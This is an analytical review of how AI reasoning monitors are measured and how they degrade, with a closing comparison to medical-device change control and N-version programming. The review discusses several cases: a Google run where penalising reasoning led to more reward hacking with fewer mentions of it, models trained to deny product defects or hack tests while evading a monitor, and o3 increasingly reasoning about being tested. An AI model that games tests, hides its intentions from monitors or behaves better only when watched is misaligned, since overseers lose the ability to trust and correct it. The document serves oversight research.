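OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, the company's main attempt to measure monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the important properties of a system's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the system, so comparing two versions of a system requires the same monitor for both. OpenAI built 13 evaluations in three groups.

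In an **intervention test**, testers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the result. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies six of OpenAI's evaluations to 12 models, describes running each question with and without the change to find its effect.

**Process tests** use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

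**Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that testers can measure without reading the model's reasoning. For example, if a coding task cannot be done honestly, a model that passes the task's tests must have cheated. The monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict whether the model cheated.

OpenAI's main score is called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define it as the product of two rates:

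g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and leaves 90 of the honest ones unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of the runs at random scores 0.25.

The score gives equal weight to both rates, so monitors with the same score can differ greatly in practice. A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate also scores 0.72. On a system with a million harmless actions a day, it would raise 200,000 false alarms, twice as many as the monitor in the example.

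Intervention tests need a further correction, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The hint is then responsible for at least 60 of the 80 answers, or 75%. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 (60%) to the hint, its score is 60% / 75% = 0.8. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

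score = min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 ).

In this example, X = 1 means the hint was present, Y = 1 means the model gave the hinted answer, and Z = 1 means the monitor attributed the answer to the hint. R is the share of those answers that the hint caused, here 0.75.

The score of 0.8 is the best case, in which all 48 of the monitor's attributions were among the 60 answers that the hint caused. If 20 were among the other answers, the monitor detected only 28 of the 60, or 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind. True detection could therefore fall from 80% to 47% during training while the score stays at 0.8.

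### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI found in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions and outputs in almost every setting. OpenAI's models were generally very monitorable, but they scored very low on a set of moral dilemmas that tested whether a model's reasoning reveals an attempt to please the user.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking a model a follow-up question about its answer, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up.

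OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out that monitorability would fall in much larger runs.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training computing power varied by up to a factor of 100. It then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could be nearly as capable as a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes did not fit the trend.

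These results mean that ordinary business decisions can make a monitor outdated. If an operator lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money, the monitor has less text to read and probably a lower recall, even though the model's weights and version number are the same.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

The grader that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is often another language model. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let some graders see models' reasoning when it built a tool to detect such graders and ran it on past training. According to OpenAI's 2026 disclosure, the error affected under 3.8% of the training samples of the most affected models. Redwood Research, a safety organization that saw a draft of the disclosure, gives a figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during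 RL"*.

Accidents like this are natural experiments on models that companies released. They show how a change in training affected the reasoning, although nobody designed them to provide a clean comparison.

To check whether access to the reasoning had changed the graders' scores, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. It found no effect that it could distinguish from that of slightly rewording the grader's instructions. It then tracked the monitorability score during the affected stages of training, where it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. Finally, it cited experiments in which varying amounts of reinforcement learning had not changed various properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments put pressure on the reasoning in more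 samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, rewording a grader's instructions might change its verdict in 3% of cases, so the comparison of graders could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts.

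Redwood also describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader penalizes only those samples. Since 1.5% of all samples are affected, that is 15 samples per million. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood argues that in a very large training run, even this small share could amount to more reinforcement learning than most published experiments use. The post gives the share as 150 per million because of an arithmetic error, which makes this argument look stronger than it is.

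The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had made the models suppress such remarks. Even if it had, a monitor that looks for harmful actions would probably work about as well as before. Developers who read the reasoning for early signs of bad goals would lose the most.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. During the training of three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, an error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes, most of them near the end of training.

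Anthropic's 8% is not necessarily worse than OpenAI's 3.8%, because the effect also depends on how much the reasoning changed the scores. A grader whose scores did not depend on the reasoning would do no harm, even if it had access to all of it.

At both companies, the people relying on the monitors did not know that this part of training had changed, so a rule requiring revalidation after a known change to the training method would not have applied. Measuring monitorability on every new version would avoid this problem but would still miss effects as narrow as the one in Redwood's example.

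### Google's training run

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

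During the run, the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run at Google, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Letting the grader see the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in the first run.

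Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that a 26% rise in the features associated with hacking means a 26% rise in hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

If a monitor caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, its recall would fall from 89% to 64%. It would miss four times as many hacks but raise 10% fewer alarms, so its operator might conclude that the penalty was working. An operator who only counted hack-related words would see a larger apparent improvement, of 61%.

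This makes the run an example of a coupled fault, because the model hacked more often while mentioning a smaller share of the hacks in its reasoning. Alarms fell by only 10%, which made the combined change harder to detect than either change alone. The extra hacking alone would have raised alarms by 26%, and the lower mention rate alone would have reduced them by 28%.

It is less certain that the penalty caused both changes. Google compared how often the model mentioned hacking, and the rise in hacking itself may have come from the ordinary reward for passing tests. The operator would still have the same problem, because the training run as a whole would have caused both changes by rewarding hacks that passed and penalizing the model for mentioning them.

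Google could detect the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who judged the run only by the reasoning could not have counted them.

### Reinforcement learning that raises monitorability

Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the link. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and rewarded only the accuracy and format of the answers. They measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to test questions.

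In the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by an average of 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. OpenAI also saw an early rise followed by little change. The largest gains came from data that included tasks with detailed instructions. Training the larger model on science questions alone made it less monitorable, even on science questions.

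Monitorability did not consistently rise with capability, so a developer can't infer it from a model's test results. Letting the smaller model write longer responses during training improved its performance slightly but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. However, it shows that not every way of lengthening reasoning makes a model safer.

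Xiong and colleagues traced the gains partly to the models' responses becoming less varied, which may have made them easier to read. They also measured attention, the internal weighting that controls how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. The most monitorable versions had higher attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall.

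That pattern suggests that the monitor's score can rise even if the reasoning has no more influence on the answer than before. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that follows its prompt more closely is more likely to mention them. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability".

To test whether the gains in monitorability were real, researchers replaced the conclusion of the model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed to match. Versions of the 4-billion-parameter model with higher monitorability scores tended to follow the altered reasoning more often, which supports the view that the gains were real. For the smaller model, this relation held in maths but was less consistent on general questions.

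### A training stage to restore monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues went further and trained models specifically to be monitorable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries information about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning z and its output o is

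r = (1/|o|) · [ log π(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |o| is the length of the output and π is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose there are two pieces of reasoning, and a certain output has a probability of 90% after one and 10% after the other. The average is 50%, so the reward for the first, before dividing by length, is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output were equally likely after both, the reward would be zero.

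The method doesn't need labels for harmful behaviour or verdicts from a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy any particular monitor. A constraint limits how much the output that follows a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from giving words new meanings that only it can use.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. The first had learned to write shorter reasoning. Another language model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On difficult science questions, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

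The other two models had become deceptive as well as hard to monitor. One was a coding model trained against a monitor, and the other was a customer-support model that had read documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that would look for signs of concealment. In the table, the coding model's harmful behaviour is hacking the tests, and the support model's is denying a known defect. The last column is the share of all cases that are both harmful and missed, calculated from the averages in the other two columns.

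| | Harmful behaviour | Recall | Harmful and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, degraded | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| After training | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| After training without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Support model, degraded | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| After training | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |
| After training without the constraint | 0% | none to detect | 0% |

Both models improved greatly, but much of the improvement came from better behaviour. If the coding model's recall had stayed at 1.4%, the fall in hacking would still have cut missed hacks from 85% to 26% of cases. Better recall accounts for the further fall to 17%. Better behaviour accounts for about three fifths of the support model's improvement.

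Anwar and colleagues distinguish "replacement", in which the model switches to different reasoning and different behaviour, from "revelation", in which it does the same thing but discloses it. Revelation is more direct evidence that the monitor has been repaired. Replacement is welcome when the new behaviour is better, but the method rewards only informative reasoning, not good behaviour.

The training also did not return the models to their original state. The support model denied a defect in 0.7% of cases before its degradation and in 24.5% after the repair. The repaired coding model still hacked the tests in about a quarter of cases, and the monitor missed most of those hacks.

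### A better score or a stronger link

The coding results also show that a single score can be misleading. The version trained without the constraint has a higher g-mean² than the version trained with it (0.44 versus 0.36), but also a higher false-positive rate (20.1% versus 3.9%). An operator with many harmless cases would probably prefer the version trained with the constraint, despite its lower score.

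Monitors that had no part in the training provide more convincing evidence of a stronger link, because gains across several of them are hard to explain as a quirk of one monitor. Anwar and colleagues applied the method to a model that they had not degraded, then tested how well two language models and an activation probe could predict whether its responses would be unsafe. On one benchmark, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for one language model, from 63.8% to 74.6% for the other, and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe. All three also improved on two other benchmarks.

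The researchers also tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. They had models continue from successively longer parts of their reasoning and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On the science questions, 41.9% of the original model's chains of thought contained such a passage. Training for brevity reduced this to 37.4%, and the repair raised it to 40.9% or 41.9%, depending on how tight the constraint was. Each figure is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way, which is larger than the whole change, so the apparent recovery could be due to chance.

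On moral dilemmas, another model had such a passage in only 15% of its reasoning. The training raised this to 18% and nearly doubled the length of the reasoning. Most of this reasoning had no measurable effect on the answer.

*Learning to Be Monitored* points out that written reasoning can help a monitor even if it doesn't cause the answer. If something inside the model produces both the text and the behaviour, the text can predict the behaviour very well. But this link is likely to be less stable than a causal one, because training could change the text without affecting the behaviour.

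It also isn't enough for the reasoning to influence the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues combined the reasoning of one version of the coding model with the code-writing of the other and found that most of the improvement came from the new reasoning. The degraded model could already turn that reasoning into correct code, so its own reasoning was probably influencing its code all along, even though the monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. To show that training has restored the link, a developer would need evidence that the reasoning affects the behaviour and that a monitor can read it, including for behaviours that the training did not target.

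Anwar and colleagues worked with models that they or others had deliberately degraded, and they do not establish whether the gains in monitorability would persist after later training. A developer who uses their method as the last stage before release would have to measure monitorability again after the next update.

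## Pre-deployment evaluation of systems that keep changing

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers give a model dangerous or tempting tasks before its release and record what it does, whereas probes and chain-of-thought monitors run while a model is in use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government AI safety institute usually receives a model from its developer, tests it and reports on its abilities and risks, and the developer then decides whether to release it.

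The report is useful to the public only if people use the model that the institute tested. When a model's weights are frozen, the Initiative treats the results as valid until the next version. But suppose experts test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's weights then change a little with every conversation. After enough conversations, their findings describe a model that nobody uses any more.

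### Systems that learn during use

The Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, which gradually refuses less as it learns from users' reactions, could also drift in other ways. It might learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and become better at exploiting them than it was when evaluators judged its ability limited. It might also learn to recognize the formal questions and systematic probing typical of a test, and respond to them more cautiously.

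Current products can produce similar effects without learning during use. A model that can search the web can find vulnerability reports published after its evaluation. A model with memory may recall that a user once claimed to be a security professional, and refuse that user less often afterward. The developer would have to train a new version on user feedback for refusals to weaken across all users, and that would give evaluators an obvious time to test again.

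Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes to the documents it retrieves. An operator can delete a harmful document, but the Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. New learning could also overwrite the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights.

The Initiative proposes limiting how far a deployed model may move from the tested version and retesting it automatically if it goes further. This requires a measure of distance that reflects harm, and the size of an update is a poor one, as Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs showed for probes. Another proposal is to check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there, but current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model stays the same. If testing is continuous, a system that learns from all its interactions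 also learns from its tests and may simply learn to pass them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model with fixed weights can also behave worse in use than in testing if it can tell the two apart. In this case, the testers chose inputs on which the model behaves unusually well. Repeating the test would give the same misleading result, so the remedy is a test that looks more like real use.

OpenAI measured how often its o3 model reasons about being tested in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The researchers gave alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, to versions of o3 taken from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included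 no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

A rise of that size can distort a comparison between versions. Suppose two versions of a model each misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 1% when they do. If the older version suspects a test in 2% of runs, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If the newer version suspects one in 20.6% of runs, they measure 8.1%. Misbehaviour appears to have fallen by a sixth, but the newer version behaves no better in real use. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate would be 1.9%.

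However, models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond what the task describes. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and must then send a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if they seem too power-seeking. Metagaming increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

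OpenAI also compared the version of o3 at the end of this stage with the model that it released after further training, including alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Records that the model has a motive to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

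OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing about oversight. Remarks about oversight also became harder to count during training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever was monitoring or grading it, and the researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts themselves. A keyword search written for an early version would have missed many remarks in later ones.

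In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two rates come from different models, and both are minimums because people checked only flagged cases. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

### The cost of detecting a change

An operator who wants to know how well a monitor works now needs evidence from actual use. The basic procedure is to record a baseline, decide how much loss is tolerable, sample cases from use, label them and compare. Guan and colleagues express this as a rule for any measure of performance m, in which a system has degraded when

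m(now) < m(baseline) − δ,

where δ is the tolerated loss. A small sample can break this rule by chance, so Dolin and colleagues turn it into a statistical test. The operator assumes that the loss is within the tolerance and raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption.

The number of labelled harmful cases this takes depends on the two levels of recall that the operator wants to tell apart, p₀ and p₁. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, the usual normal approximation gives

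n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

In the million-action example, one action in 10,000 was harmful and recall fell from 95% to 80%. By the formula, an operator needs 22 harmful cases and would have to read about 220,000 randomly sampled actions to find them. At one minute each, that is about two years of full-time work for one person.

| Recall under the assumption | Recall to detect | Harmful cases | Actions to read |
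|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (no loss tolerated) | 80% | 22 | 220,000 |
| 90% (5 points tolerated) | 80% | 69 | 690,000 |
| 95% (no loss tolerated) | 90% | 150 | 1,500,000 |

Tolerating a loss of five points triples the number of cases needed, because the operator must then distinguish 80% from 90% rather than from 95%. These figures are also valid only if the baseline is known exactly, and the approximation is rough for small samples. An exact calculation for the first row gives 27 cases, with an alarm if the monitor misses four or more.

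The labels also have to be very accurate. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful, a sample of 220,000 will contain about 220 false cases and 22 real ones. The monitor will have flagged almost none of the false cases, so its recall will appear to be below 10%. Someone therefore has to recheck every action that a reviewer labels harmful.

Repeating the test also adds false alarms. An operator who runs it every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

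### Targeted samples and planted cases

Dolin and colleagues suggest testing first for a change in the data, and checking performance only if there is one. This saves labels while the data stay the same, but a shift of 20 actions in a million would probably not trigger the performance check.

With targeted sampling, reviewers check the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose a second monitor picks the 10,000 most suspicious actions among those the first did not flag, and these include 15 of the 20 misses. A reviewer then reads about 670 actions for each miss found, compared with 50,000 under random sampling. This reduces the reviewer's work only if the second monitor detects what the first one misses. If an update produced a kind of harm that neither detects, the reviewer would find fewer misses and might conclude that recall had improved. A random sample of the remaining actions would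 guard against this, but a small one would usually contain no misses.

Operators can also replace a label that is hard to collect with one that is easier to collect. Dolin and colleagues give the example of hospitals that use readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes after 90 days. The operator of a coding agent could similarly count how often users reverse its changes. These substitutes can become less accurate over time, and an operator can detect this only by still collecting some of the original labels.

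Planted test cases make the search unnecessary. The operator writes harmful actions, mixes them into the monitor's normal input and counts how many it flags. A few dozen are enough for the comparison above, and their labels are certain. But planted cases measure only how well the monitor recognizes each kind of harm the operator thought to include, not how common each kind is in use. In the million-action example, a planted set written before the update would contain few actions of the kind that became more common, so recall on it would still be about 95%.

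An operator could instead put the monitored system in a situation that tempts it to act harmfully. This would produce harmful actions typical of the current version, provided the system does not recognize the situation as a test.

Planted cases are best for checking whether the monitor still works, and targeted samples are best for finding new kinds of harm to include in later planted cases. Only a random sample measures overall recall without assuming where the harm is.

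### When a monitor alters its own evidence

All of these methods assume that someone can eventually find out which cases were harmful. Acting on a warning can make this impossible, as in a well-studied case from medicine. TREWS, an algorithm that some hospitals use, estimates the probability that a patient will develop septic shock under standard care. When it warns of a high risk, clinicians are more likely to give antibiotics early, and nobody can then observe what would have happened to the patient without them.

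Suppose the algorithm gives each of 100 patients a 50% risk of septic shock, clinicians treat them all, and ten develop it. The records would look the same whether the algorithm was right and treatment prevented 40 cases, or the true risk was 10% and treatment did nothing.

One solution is to check the algorithm only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix changes as clinicians' trust in the algorithm changes. Measures that average over all untreated patients, such as AUC, can therefore change even if the algorithm is as good as before. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose checking performance separately at each level of predicted risk. For example, among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should fall ill.

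This works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The comparison can also account for other facts in the patients' records, but the assumption fails if clinicians base treatment on something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks.

The other assumption allows for such hidden knowledge but requires the bias it causes to stay constant. Suppose 30% of patients at a certain predicted risk would fall ill without treatment, but only 24% of the untreated ones do, because clinicians tend to treat the sicker patients. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 34% and the bias is still six points, the true risk has risen to 40%. Both figures rise by ten points because the bias cancels out. This approach still assumes stability, but in the clinicians'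 behavior instead of the algorithm's.

To detect a change without repeating a separate test every month, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between outcomes y (1 for ill, 0 for well) and predicted risks p, starting from every possible moment of change t′, and takes the largest total:

C(t) = max over t′ of | Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) |, for patients i from t′ to t.

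If the predicted risk is 30% and the true risk rises to 40%, each patient adds 0.1 to the running total on average. After 100 patients the total is about 10, while chance alone would typically produce about 4.6. The alarm threshold comes from simulating many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and it controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

Feng and colleagues found in simulations that clinicians' excessive trust in an algorithm can delay the alarm. If clinicians treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the algorithm has become less accurate mainly for those patients, few of the patients whose outcomes would reveal the problem remain untreated. When accuracy fell as much for low-risk patients as for high-risk ones, trust made little difference. If the clinicians' hidden bias changed at the same time as the risk, in a way that masked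 the change, the chance of detecting it fell by 30%.

They also applied the method to old hospital records, using an algorithm that predicted nausea after surgery. They trained it on data up to May 2019 and started monitoring in December. The total began to rise around May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the alarm came only late in the year. A version retrained after every ten patients triggered no alarm. They used 40% of the new data for retraining and 60% for monitoring, because using the same cases for both would have biased the check.

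For patients whom clinicians almost always treat, no calculation can replace the missing outcomes. Feng and colleagues mention an option from other work, which is to withhold the algorithm's advice for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

AI monitoring has a milder form of this problem. A reviewer can often read a blocked command and tell that it was harmful, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have fared untreated. But if a monitor stops an agent at its first suspicious step, nobody learns whether the agent would have done harm. Developers also turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and train their models to do better on them. OpenAI warns that this could favour models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

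### Change control plans

A company that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for certain changes in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in 2022.

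Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan describes each intended change, gives a protocol for developing and testing it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The protocol must include acceptance criteria that the company sets beforehand. For an AI monitor, such a plan might allow a developer to fine-tune the monitored system on new programming languages, as long as the monitor afterwards catches at least 90% of 300 specified test cases and flags no more than 0.1% of harmless actions.

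The FDA recommends that a company's plan contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. It will consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that companies set boundaries for them. A company will probably need a new application if it makes a change that is not in the plan or does not follow the protocol. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

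US law also limits gradual decline. A company can get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but the comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes made under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version. Developers of AI monitors could likewise test every update against a fixed baseline, which would prevent small losses from adding up. If each update were instead compared with the previous version and allowed to lose two percentage points of recall, ten updates could lower recall from 95% to 75% without failing a test.

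General-purpose models fit this scheme only in part. The FDA began to address this in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that devices using generative AI accept open-ended inputs, and that their behaviour can change with the model, the prompts, the documents they retrieve or the safeguards around them. The FDA names change control plans as one possible way to handle some anticipated changes.

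Many changes short of retraining would suit such a plan. A developer can specify in advance that it will store the weights in fewer bits, add a particular tool or revise a prompt, and can say which tests it will repeat. Retraining a general-purpose model can affect thousands of abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. The developer can promise to repeat a fixed set of tests, but it cannot list the changes in behaviour beforehand, which the FDA expects for a device. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use that could limit the plan. A company that uses one only to sort insurance claims could write a much narrower plan than the model's developer.

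That company may not control the model, though, and it cannot follow its plan after an update it doesn't know about. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect changes to models that other companies supply. According to Covington, possible answers include contracts and technical controls. A contract could require notice before each update, or guarantee access to the old version until the company has finished its tests.

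The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and regular review of samples by clinicians. The amount of sampling needed, discussed above, weakens the case for this exchange when harms are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an occasional review of a few hundred cases would usually include no harmful ones.

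Another idea in the discussion paper is "shadow deployment", in which a device runs on real cases without affecting patients' care. Testers would get realistic inputs, which a model is less likely to recognize as a test, and outcomes that the model's advice has not altered. Shadow deployment is harder with an AI agent because its later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. For example, a coding agent that cannot change the database never reaches the steps that would follow the change.

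## Whether independently written programs fail independently

No single test or monitor catches everything, so developers often use several. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are statistically independent, both fail at once only one time in a million. Independence means that a failure of one safeguard does not change the chance that the other fails. Without it, the two could fail together as often as once in a thousand times, or never.

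When hardware fails from wear, engineers can often make it plausible that components fail independently by giving each one its own power supply and housing. Spare copies don't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. N-version programming is meant to avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program separately from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output.

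Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much a system's chance of failure depends on whether its program versions fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on an input with probability p, a majority of them fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million and the programs run once a second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to somewhat under 1%.

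### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Airbus already used a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used another pair for signals around Gothenburg.

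Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a small anti-missile program in Pascal without discussing it with the others. The program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

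The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs was wrong. The students did well by this standard. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

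To work out how often independent programs would fail together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The probabilities that no program fails on an input, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

P₁ = Σ P₀ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ),

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

In n tests, the expected number of joint failures is n · P_more. If the observed number is K, the test statistic is

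z = (K − n P_more) / √( n P_more (1 − P_more) ),

which gives the gap between the two in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 joint failures, and z was 100.51. The paper does not print the expected number, but its figures imply about 126, a tenth of what they observed.

| Programs failing on the same input | Tests |
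|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to attribute to chance. At these failure rates, three or more independent programs would fail together less than once in a million tests, but here it happened 704 times. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all 323 of the same tests. Two independent programs with their failure rates would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

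About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. One of these shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. The angle they form can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the same case, not through copying but because they had the same gap in their knowledge of geometry. This fault caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of the same tests.

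Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, so reliability figures that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

### The critics

The objections came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

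In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 further tests only screened programs for the experiment. The programs were also far more reliable than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, which failed on 27% of inputs on average, although those inputs may have been unusually difficult.

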